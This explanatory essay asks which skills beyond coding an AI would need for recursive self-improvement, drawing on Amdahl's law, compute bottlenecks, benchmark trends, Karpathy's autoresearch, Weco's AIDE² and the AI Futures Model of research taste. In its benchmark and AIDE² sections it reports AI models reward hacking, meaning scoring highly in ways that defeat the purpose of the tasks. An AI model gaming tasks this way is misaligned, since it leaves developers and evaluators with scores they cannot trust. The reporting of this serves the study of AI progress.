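# Which skills beyond coding an AI system would need for recursive self-improvement

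## Recursive self-improvement and the work of AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes the next one easier. An AI company carries out part of this loop whenever it uses one model to help build the next. People disagree about how much of the work a model would have to take over before the loop could run without humans, and about which skills it would need. Much of the disagreement is about how AI researchers spend their time and which of their tasks delay the rest.

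### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known early form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because Good's definition assumes the machine has whatever skills machine design requires, he had no reason to ask which skills matter. That question arises only for machines that are good at some things and poor at others, as existing AI systems are.

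Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, concentrated on the feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two ways of holding a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total grows linearly, while an owner who reinvests it gets compound growth. The spender's total has the form y = f(t), where the amount depends only on the time elapsed. With reinvestment, the form becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of growth depends on the current amount.

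Feedback does not guarantee growth, though. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it optimises its own code, it gets one speedup, perhaps 50%, and then never improves again. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall or improve very fast, and that steady progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome. That forecast relies on loose comparisons with evolution and the history of science, and Yudkowsky doubted that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. The compiler example gives firmer support for the claim that a system can improve itself without human help and still stop improving.

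Yudkowsky pictured a program rewriting its own algorithms. The process is less direct at AI companies, where staff, with help from AI, run experiments, find a better way to train models, and train a new one. Recursive self-improvement of this kind would therefore happen through AI R&D, which is all the work of developing AI systems, from choosing questions to training, testing and fixing models.

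### Faster researchers, automated research and acceleration

Writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to very different situations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses it only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." The process has therefore already begun by Forethought's definition but not by Anthropic's.

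AI can speed up human researchers while people still decide what is worth doing. Anthropic says that until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents as people did at any other technology company. They then used chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files, and from 2025 they had coding agents that could write and edit whole files. The speedup is usually measured as labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

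Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines AI that does all the research as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI systems in their place.

**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that progress keeps speeding up because of AI's own contribution, without faster growth in hardware or staff. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the simplest mechanism in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

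AI research could be fully automated without progress continuing to accelerate. Suppose the first round of fully automated research makes an AI 10% better at research, the next round adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never passes about 21%. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of finding another. A long series of automated improvements also does not show that recursive improvement is happening. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes repeated optimisation from recursive improvement, in which a system also gets better at producing later improvements. The survey finds some cases of recursive improvement in limited settings, but none that establishes reliable acceleration.

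### What AI researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running experiments, and analysing the results. It counts writing code and gathering data as parts of experiment design. A finer division is more useful for deciding which skills an AI would need, since a person can be excellent at writing code for an experiment and poor at deciding which experiment to run. Companies also have to allocate computing power and coordinate their staff.

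Take an invented project: does a model learn mathematics better if it sees easy problems before hard ones?

| Step | Example | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Deciding that the order of problems deserves a month's work, ahead of a new network design | No |
| Designing experiments | Choosing to train two small models on the same problems, one in order of difficulty and one in random order, and settling beforehand how big a difference would count | No |
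| Implementation | Writing and debugging the program that sorts the problems and trains both models | Yes |
| Gathering data | Collecting 100,000 problems with correct answers and grading their difficulty | Partly |
| Running and watching experiments | Spreading the training over many machines and stopping a run when its error suddenly climbs | Partly |
| Interpreting results | Working out whether the ordering helped, or whether the sorting program had also removed duplicate problems | Mostly not |
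| Allocating compute | Deciding whether to repeat the test at a hundred times the size while another team waits for the machines | No |
| Coordinating people | Stopping a second team from changing the problem set halfway through the comparison | No |

Implementation means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that has already been chosen. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats turning a specification into software as a normal software engineering task, whatever the idea behind it. The "partly" rows are harder to classify. A program can download problems, filter them and restart a crashed run, but Chan and colleagues point out that watching a large training run can involve rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Interpretation also involves some coding, such as producing the charts, but the chart for the invented project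 would look the same whether the ordering or the missing duplicates had caused the result.

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. A researcher with good taste pursues fewer unproductive ideas and so learns more from each experiment. Taste also matters for allocating compute, because a large run relies on the judgment that a result from small models will hold for large ones.

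Coordination is another relevant skill. Forethought notes, in describing a standard model of economic growth, that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. AI workers face a similar problem. Epoch AI gives the example of teams of AI agents that share a project. Better coordination lets one project usefully run more computing power at once.

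*AI 2027*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, has separate milestones for coding and for AI research as a whole, which the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes. A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher. An AI could reach the first milestone and still need people for most of the steps in the table.

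### Why the slow steps matter

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week. If coding becomes instantaneous, the other 20 hours remain, and the researcher can finish two old weeks' work in one. Work goes at most twice as fast, however good the coding AI. If coding takes 90% of the time, the limit is ten times. Speeds short of instantaneous bring much of the gain: coding at ten times the old speed gives 1.8 times the output when coding is half the job, and 5.3 times when it is 90%.

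The law assumes a fixed recipe, in which every piece of research needs the same amount of each step. Researchers can change the recipe. When code becomes cheap, someone who would have thought for a week about the best version of an experiment can try five versions by Wednesday. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, models this with a number σ that describes how well coding can stand in for other work. With coding at half of all working time, at g times its old speed, and with researchers dividing their hours as well as they can, output rises by a factor of

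(0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the expression needs its limiting form, which is the square root of g. Higher values loosen the bottleneck quickly:

| σ | Output when coding is 8 times as fast | Output when coding is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.5 times | no limit |

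So the limit of two depends on an assumption about research as well as on arithmetic. The assumption changes the answer moderately when coding is eight times faster, and much more when coding is very fast. Kwa argues from the growth in Anthropic's code output that σ is probably at least 0.5, but this assumes that new lines of code are worth about as much as old ones. Kwa also has substantial uncertainty about the half share, which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable.

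Another response to the Amdahl's law objection is to interpret each *AI 2027* milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant skill, as a comment in the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* does. A system then counts as a superhuman researcher only once it beats people at every task that would otherwise be a bottleneck. This answers the objection for progress after the milestone, but it doesn't make the milestone arrive sooner, since the date now depends on the skill that AI acquires last.

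### Labour and experiment compute

Researchers can rarely tell whether a training method works without training models with it and checking the results. This requires experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from the power used to train the final model or run AI workers. Even researchers who never slept would spend time waiting for machines. If a company's machines can run twenty experiments a week and its team writes code for two hundred, most of those experiments will have to wait.

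A common formula combines the two inputs:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

It comes from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. "Progress" here means the speed of AI R&D, mainly algorithmic progress, which is getting the same capability from less computing power through better methods. "Compute" is the computing power used for experiments, and "labour" is how fast the researchers work.

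A company with ten times the labour and the same compute would progress about 3.5 times as fast, since 10^0.55 is about 3.5. With ten times the compute as well, it would progress ten times as fast, because the exponents add up to one. A company would need about 3.5 times the labour to double progress through labour alone.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can increase research labour. If the mix of tasks stays fixed and coding takes half of all working time, instantaneous coding can at most double labour, which speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times. If coding takes 90% of the time, labour can rise tenfold, as in the case above, and algorithmic progress speeds up by about 3.5 times. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Faster researchers do not make those runs larger, so the speed-up in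 overall AI progress is about 2.7 times rather than 3.5.

The exponents are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. Redwood Research also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponents are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Ten times the labour would speed up progress fivefold in the first case and twofold in the second. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so extra labour alone adds nothing. Redwood Research offers its own formula as a rough guide for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The formula describes the speed of progress at one moment and doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out.

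"Labour" is also a crude measure. Redwood Research uses it to mean the same people working faster, and considers ten times as many people worth much less than the same people at ten times the speed. The formula has no separate term for research taste. Yet a team that picks better experiments learns more from the same machines, so good judgement could make up for scarce compute in a way that faster typing could not. Enough fast workers could perhaps make up for poor judgement by trying more things, if there is enough compute to run them. Whether either substitution works well enough depends on which steps can stay weak, or stay human, without stopping the self-improvement loop, and people disagree widely about which steps those are.

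## The view that excellent coding is nearly enough

If most AI research is engineering, a model with excellent coding skills could keep improving AI without much originality. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this case at length in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He wrote in May 2026 that he had "reluctantly" come to believe there was a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

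In Clark's view, AI research occasionally advances through an idea that changes the whole field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Mostly, though, researchers take a system that works, enlarge it or its training data, see what breaks, fix that and enlarge it again. Much of the remaining work is running known experiments with different settings. Clark calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering and thinks AI can already do much of it, perhaps all. He doubts that models can yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that they could advance the field without such ideas, though more slowly.

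### Clark's benchmarks

Clark relies on the combined trend of many benchmarks, each of which covers one part of the work.

| Test | What the AI system does | Early result | Latest result Clark cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fixes real problems in public software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reruns the code of published papers and answers questions about the output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
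| MLE-Bench | Builds models for 75 past data-science competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training speed test | Makes a small training program run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Completes software tasks of increasing length | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the speed test, Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

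People were still well ahead on one of Clark's tests. PostTrainBench gives an AI system a small, partly trained model and a benchmark to improve it on. The best systems in April 2026 scored 25% to 28%, while the versions made by the models' own developers scored 51%. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on an open safety problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Clark also cites that work, and notes that it was small in scale and the result did not carry over to a production model.

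Some of these tests have since become less useful. OpenAI has replaced the MLE-Bench tasks that models had largely solved. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists scores of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-Bench.

A more serious problem is that the time horizon can depend on how METR counts cheating. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol reward hacking unusually often, which means it got high scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the tasks. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. At least for this model, it is therefore unclear whether the trend in Clark's essay continues past the spring of 2026.

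### Why code suits the loop

AI systems are software, so a model that writes better software can work directly on the programs that produce its successors. GV, an investor in the startup Recursive, makes this argument in its statement *Recursive Superintelligence*: "AI is code, and now AI can code."

Coding tasks also tend to be checkable, meaning that a computer can score the results quickly, cheaply and reliably. A program runs or crashes, and its output passes or fails a test. A company can therefore set a model thousands of programming problems, run its answers and train it to favour the ones that work. The finished model can use the same checks to correct its code, reading an error message, changing a line and trying again without human help. Clark's example is the kernel, a low-level program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. A computer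 can check that a kernel gives the right numbers and measure how long it takes. Clark concedes that this makes kernels unusually easy for AI to improve, so they may be a poor guide to the rest of research.

Making code easier to produce can also change which experiments people attempt. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a competition to train compact language models, reported that coding agents had made speculative ideas much easier to prototype, including some that entrants might once have thought too slow or uncertain to try. This supports the assumption in Kwa's model that more coding can partly substitute for other research work.

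### The superhuman coder of *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives a numerical definition of the "superhuman coder", the coding milestone in *AI 2027*. A company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 such agents, each doing about a month of the best engineer's programming in a day.

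The definition covers implementation and excludes having ideas and setting priorities. This fits the evidence available at the time. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from METR's time horizons and from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores, and both use problems that someone else has chosen.

They nevertheless expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. That estimate matters because Amdahl's law would limit the gain if people still had to choose every experiment. An AI with average taste could also choose the experiments, at high speed and in thousands of copies. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI progress to accelerate substantially at this point, which would bring the remaining research skills sooner.

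Their forecast also listed the gaps between good test scores and real engineering work. One gap was feedback, since RE-Bench supplies a score while a real project may begin with a vague description and no tests. Lifland estimated that closing this gap would take 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic estimated 3, and professional forecasters estimated about 18. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland moved the model's median date from 2028 to 2030. The team later found a bug that had exaggerated the help from intermediate AI systems and shifted the median by about nine months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model whose coding milestone is the **automated coder**, an AI that fully automates the coding in AI R&D.

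### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released "autoresearch", a small working research loop. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, explains that the fixed time and single score allow a fair comparison between very different changes, such as a new network design and a new training setting. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour. In the first run, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments.

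In a longer, two-day run, the agent conducted about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. The blogger adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the time needed to match the ability of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent's finds included a part of the network that lacked regularisation, a standard restraint on fitting the training data too closely. People working on the program had missed this.

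In the five weeks before the run, people had cut the same training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, according to the leaderboard in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). Nearly three-quarters of that saving came from switching to a different training dataset. The agent saved less time, but it took only two days and started from a program that people had already tuned.

Critics replied that autoresearch rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. His answer is reasonable, but Kahn points out that the agent was adjusting a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so the experiments never improved the agent itself. Karpathy also acknowledged that his training program had only 630 lines and that the work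 is far more complex at a leading company, but he called handling that complexity "just engineering".

Prime Intellect, an AI company, later ran a much longer search of the same type, with about 10,000 training runs. The agents had to train a small model in as few steps as possible, and they needed 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. They were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but depended on human records for new ideas.

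### Weco's AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, announced an experiment closer to recursive self-improvement. In its system, AIDE², one agent rewrites another's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which no one intervened.

The rewriting changed only the harness, the code around a language model that controls which attempt the model builds on, what information it receives and how it checks results. The models stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agent that did the rewriting, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash powered the agent being rewritten.

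Each round went as follows:

1. The rewriting agent proposed a new version of the other agent's code.
2. The new version worked on a set of AI R&D tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. The tasks involved training models, improving algorithms for puzzle-like optimisation problems, and improving other harnesses.
3. While it worked, the new version saw one set of scores. The system then graded its final answers on separate data that it could not see.
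4. If the average hidden grade beat the best so far, the new version became the starting point for the next round.

The system accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which humans had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version switches between five strategies, so it is less likely to get stuck refining one idea. It also uses a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which cut the typical prompt to between a seventh and a fiftieth of its former length. A good engineer might have made either change, which fits Clark's argument that unglamorous fixes add up.

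The gains carried over to work outside the grading tasks. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. On a separate set of 38 tests, the final agent's reward hacking rate was 32%, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the commercial one. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever a single case failed.

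However, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run. The revised agent got better at research tasks, but it never had to improve an agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". The agent accepted at step 47 did the rewriting in three new runs of 50 rounds, and the human-built agent did it in three more from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 in the improved agent's runs and 0.782 in the human-built agent's. The improved agent's runs reached their final level in roughly 20 rounds instead of 40, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

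AIDE² is good evidence that an agent can automatically improve another agent's research performance, but it does not yet show that each improvement makes the next one easier. There is also reason to doubt that better task scores alone make further improvement easier. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' scores on programming benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement.

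### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI measures skills of this sort with a collection of internal tests that it calls the RSI Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% at its release in July 2026, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published these component scores:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days | 50.0% | 68.3% |
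| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model on one chip | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a given benchmark within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |

The percentages measure different things. The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that the model removes, and the best human solution scores 72.4%. In PostTrainBench Lite, 100% means matching the version of the small model that its developers released. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the NanoGPT result does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate the largest training runs. It also says that the models often fall back on a narrow set of strategies in PostTrainBench Lite. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

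OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a short, loosely worded prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an OpenAI employee then clarified that most of the recipe already existed and Sol had adapted it. He thought the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. By his estimate, Sol saved considerable time on implementation, but people had already made most of the research decisions.

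Newer models do better, though unevenly. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), an independent set of tests last updated in October, gives models about a day to solve open-ended research problems. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the published human reference at training a small language model, although the two training set-ups differed. On a task to improve an existing model's financial analysis, the best system raised accuracy from 35% to 45%, well short of Vals AI's reference score of 59%. Running more experiments did not reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials on the language-model task and finished behind most of its competitors, while Claude Fable 5.1 came fourth with 47. Vals AI attributes the differences to which ideas the models tested, how long they trained them and how carefully they chose the final program.

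### Goals and scores set by people

People chose the goal and the score in all these loops. One researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that a loop may halt after one round if the AI cannot tell whether its own work is good. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement also slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Yudkowsky's optimising compiler stops improving in a similar way.

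Defenders of the coding view can reply that setting a goal takes little human time. Karpathy wrote one set of instructions and got 700 experiments from it. He thinks groups of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, with humans "(optionally)" contributing at the edges. AI companies already have many such measures, including training time, running costs and how well a model predicts text. The AIDE² results show that improvement on one set of scores can carry over to others. The Cambridge team and its collaborators have also developed a method meant to keep agents improving beyond the limit of a fixed test.

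This reply is convincing for work with a trustworthy score that is easy to obtain. It is weaker elsewhere. The benchmarks that AIDE² had not seen before also came with scores, so they don't show how the agent would do if it had to decide what was worth measuring.

Testing a change also takes more computing power as models get larger. *A-Evolve-Training* notes that most public demonstrations of automated AI research use models of about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It describes a loop that ran on models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but does not show that the loop's training recipes were competitive with human ones. A company cannot repeat its largest training run 700 times and keep the best 20 changes, so a person or a model has to judge beforehand which changes are worth the computing power.

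## The view that choosing the right experiments is the scarce skill

Writing code faster does not let a company run more experiments if its machines are already fully used. Consider again the company that codes two hundred experiments each week but can run only twenty, and suppose that twenty of the two hundred would produce something useful. If the company picks at random, it gets about two useful results that week. With perfect judgment, it would get all twenty. To get all twenty without that judgment, it would need ten times as many machines, and faster coding agents would only add to the experiments waiting to run.

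The most developed argument that research taste is the most important skill once AI can code is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a mathematical forecast released in December 2025 and revised several times since. It tracks two skills, coding and research taste, and attributes the fastest kinds of self-improvement mainly to taste.

### How taste multiplies compute

In the AI Futures Model, coding and computing power together determine experiment throughput, roughly the number of experiments a company can get through. Taste then multiplies the result:

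research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A team with twice the taste gets twice the research out of the same experiments. Throughput responds more weakly to its two inputs, because each holds the other back. A commenter who had talked the model through with its creators set out the formula in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025):

throughput = (a × C^(0.65r) + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r), with r = −0.155

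Here C is experiment compute and L is coding speed, both relative to today, and a is the weight on compute. Extra coders count for less than faster ones, so a hundred times as many coders are worth about ten times the speed. Because r is negative, throughput has a ceiling however fast the coding gets. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put that ceiling at roughly 15 times today's level in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. A ceiling of 15 implies that a is about 0.66, and the formula then gives these increases in research effort:

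| Size of the improvement | Faster coding | More experiment compute | Better taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.5 times | 6.1 times | 100 times |

The last column is true by definition, because the model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. So the table can't show that taste is powerful in practice. Its power in practice depends on whether any human or AI could have ten or a hundred times the taste of an ordinary researcher.

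The coding column is also much less certain than it looks. The forecasters' 90% range for the ceiling is 2 to 201. If the ceiling were 201 and the other values stayed the same, coding a hundred times as fast would raise research effort about ninefold, and the coding view from the previous section would look much stronger.

Research effort improves software efficiency, which is how much performance a company gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives "effective compute", the model's main measure of AI capability. As effective compute grows, AI's coding and taste improve, and these improvements feed back into research effort.

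### From automated coder to superintelligence

The first of the model's three stages ends with the automated coder. The working test is whether a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This test is easier to pass than the one for the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*.

The forecasters originally dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the task length at which AI could take over all coding. Nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, first required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and later cut the task length to one year. Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing a single parameter, which sets whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast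 for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and the other extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and took an uplift of 20 as the sign of an automated coder. He estimated that the part of uplift above 1 was doubling every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the simplest version of the method gives a date of spring 2028.

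All three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The second stage runs from the automated coder to the "superhuman AI researcher", which also has the taste of the best human researcher. At first, people still choose most experiments. AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. In the model, the company's taste is the average of everyone still choosing. That average rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then quickly once the whole company relies on AI's judgement. This stage is short if AI already has good taste by the time it has taken over the coding. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time coding is ten times as fast.

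In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it nears the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute. A "superintelligent AI researcher" surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Superintelligence meets the same standard at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Some simulations go from full research automation to superintelligence in months, while others stall until more compute arrives. With Lifland's settings, the median run took five years from automated coder to superintelligence, but Lifland expected about two, partly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The August version adds the time a company needs to train a new AI before benefiting from better software, which makes very fast runs less likely.

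### Human researchers as a scale for AI

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts taste using a scale based on differences between human researchers. The project relied mostly on surveys about how much more the best researchers at an AI company get from their experiments than the median ones do. The median researcher scores 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7.

On a bell curve, the best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ.) The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out to about 1.53. The often-quoted "3.7 times for three standard deviations" rounds 3.1 down to three, and exactly three would give 3.55.

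| Standard deviations above the median | Taste | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Median human researcher |
| 1 | 1.5 | Roughly the best in six |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | Best human researcher; superhuman AI researcher |
| 9.3 | 51 | Superintelligent AI researcher |

The last row is three times as far above the median as the best researcher, so its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50, times the median. At exactly nine standard deviations, the figure would be about 45. An AI with that much taste would learn in a week what a team of median researchers learns in a year on the same machines, even if it wrote code no faster than they do.

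Small differences in estimates for human researchers produce large differences in estimates for superintelligence. By August 2026, Lifland had raised the figure for the best researcher from 3.7 to 4, and Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, used 4.35. Cubing those figures gives 64 and 82.

The scale shows how valuable a given level of research taste is, but not when AI will reach it. To estimate the timing, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed that research taste would improve similarly as effective compute grew.

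### The taste-only singularity

A **taste-only singularity** is a self-sustaining acceleration in which, once AI does all the research, better taste makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last, without more compute or better coding.

Whether this happens depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software gives AI better taste, but each further improvement in software takes more research than the one before. Lifland quantified both effects on AXRP. When software becomes ten times as efficient, taste improves by a factor of 10^m. That tenfold gain requires the company's total stock of past research to grow by a factor of 10^β. Doublings speed up if m is greater than β.

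In the median case of December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. The effect on the timing of each doubling follows in a few steps:

1. For taste to double, the stock of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m), which is about 2.4.
2. Each doubling of taste therefore takes about 2.4 times as much research as the previous one.
3. The company is now doing research twice as fast, because its taste has doubled.
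4. The next doubling takes 2.4 / 2, or about 1.2 times as long.

So in the median case there is no taste-only singularity. If the first doubling took a year, the fourth would take about 21 months. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first of these took a year, infinitely many would take less than three and a half years in total, although in practice the limits of intelligence would stop the process.

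In the median case, however, doublings would stop getting slower if m were only 27% higher. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. In August 2026, Lifland raised the estimated rate of improvement in AI's research taste by about a tenth, influenced by P-Zero Research's then unpublished tests of that skill.

Progress can also accelerate without a taste-only singularity, because real companies keep buying computers and coding keeps improving. Many of the simulations that had no such singularity still reached superintelligence quickly.

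### Why the forecasts moved

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the models published with *AI 2027*. For the superhuman coder, one of the older models gave January 2027, or September 2028 if time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate. The new model gave December 2031. The forecasters divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
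|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The older model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Lifland explained on AXRP that even an AI that sped up research a millionfold would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could be. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI would help before full automation, and about half of that overestimate came from the bug they had found in the older model.

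Most of the delay came from better modelling, and less from new evidence about AI. The last row matters most for the argument about taste. Recognising that experiments need machines, and that code can't replace them, added about a year.

The AI Futures Project says in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that news reports exaggerated the change by comparing the older forecast's most likely year with the newer forecast's median. Between the release of *AI 2027* and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

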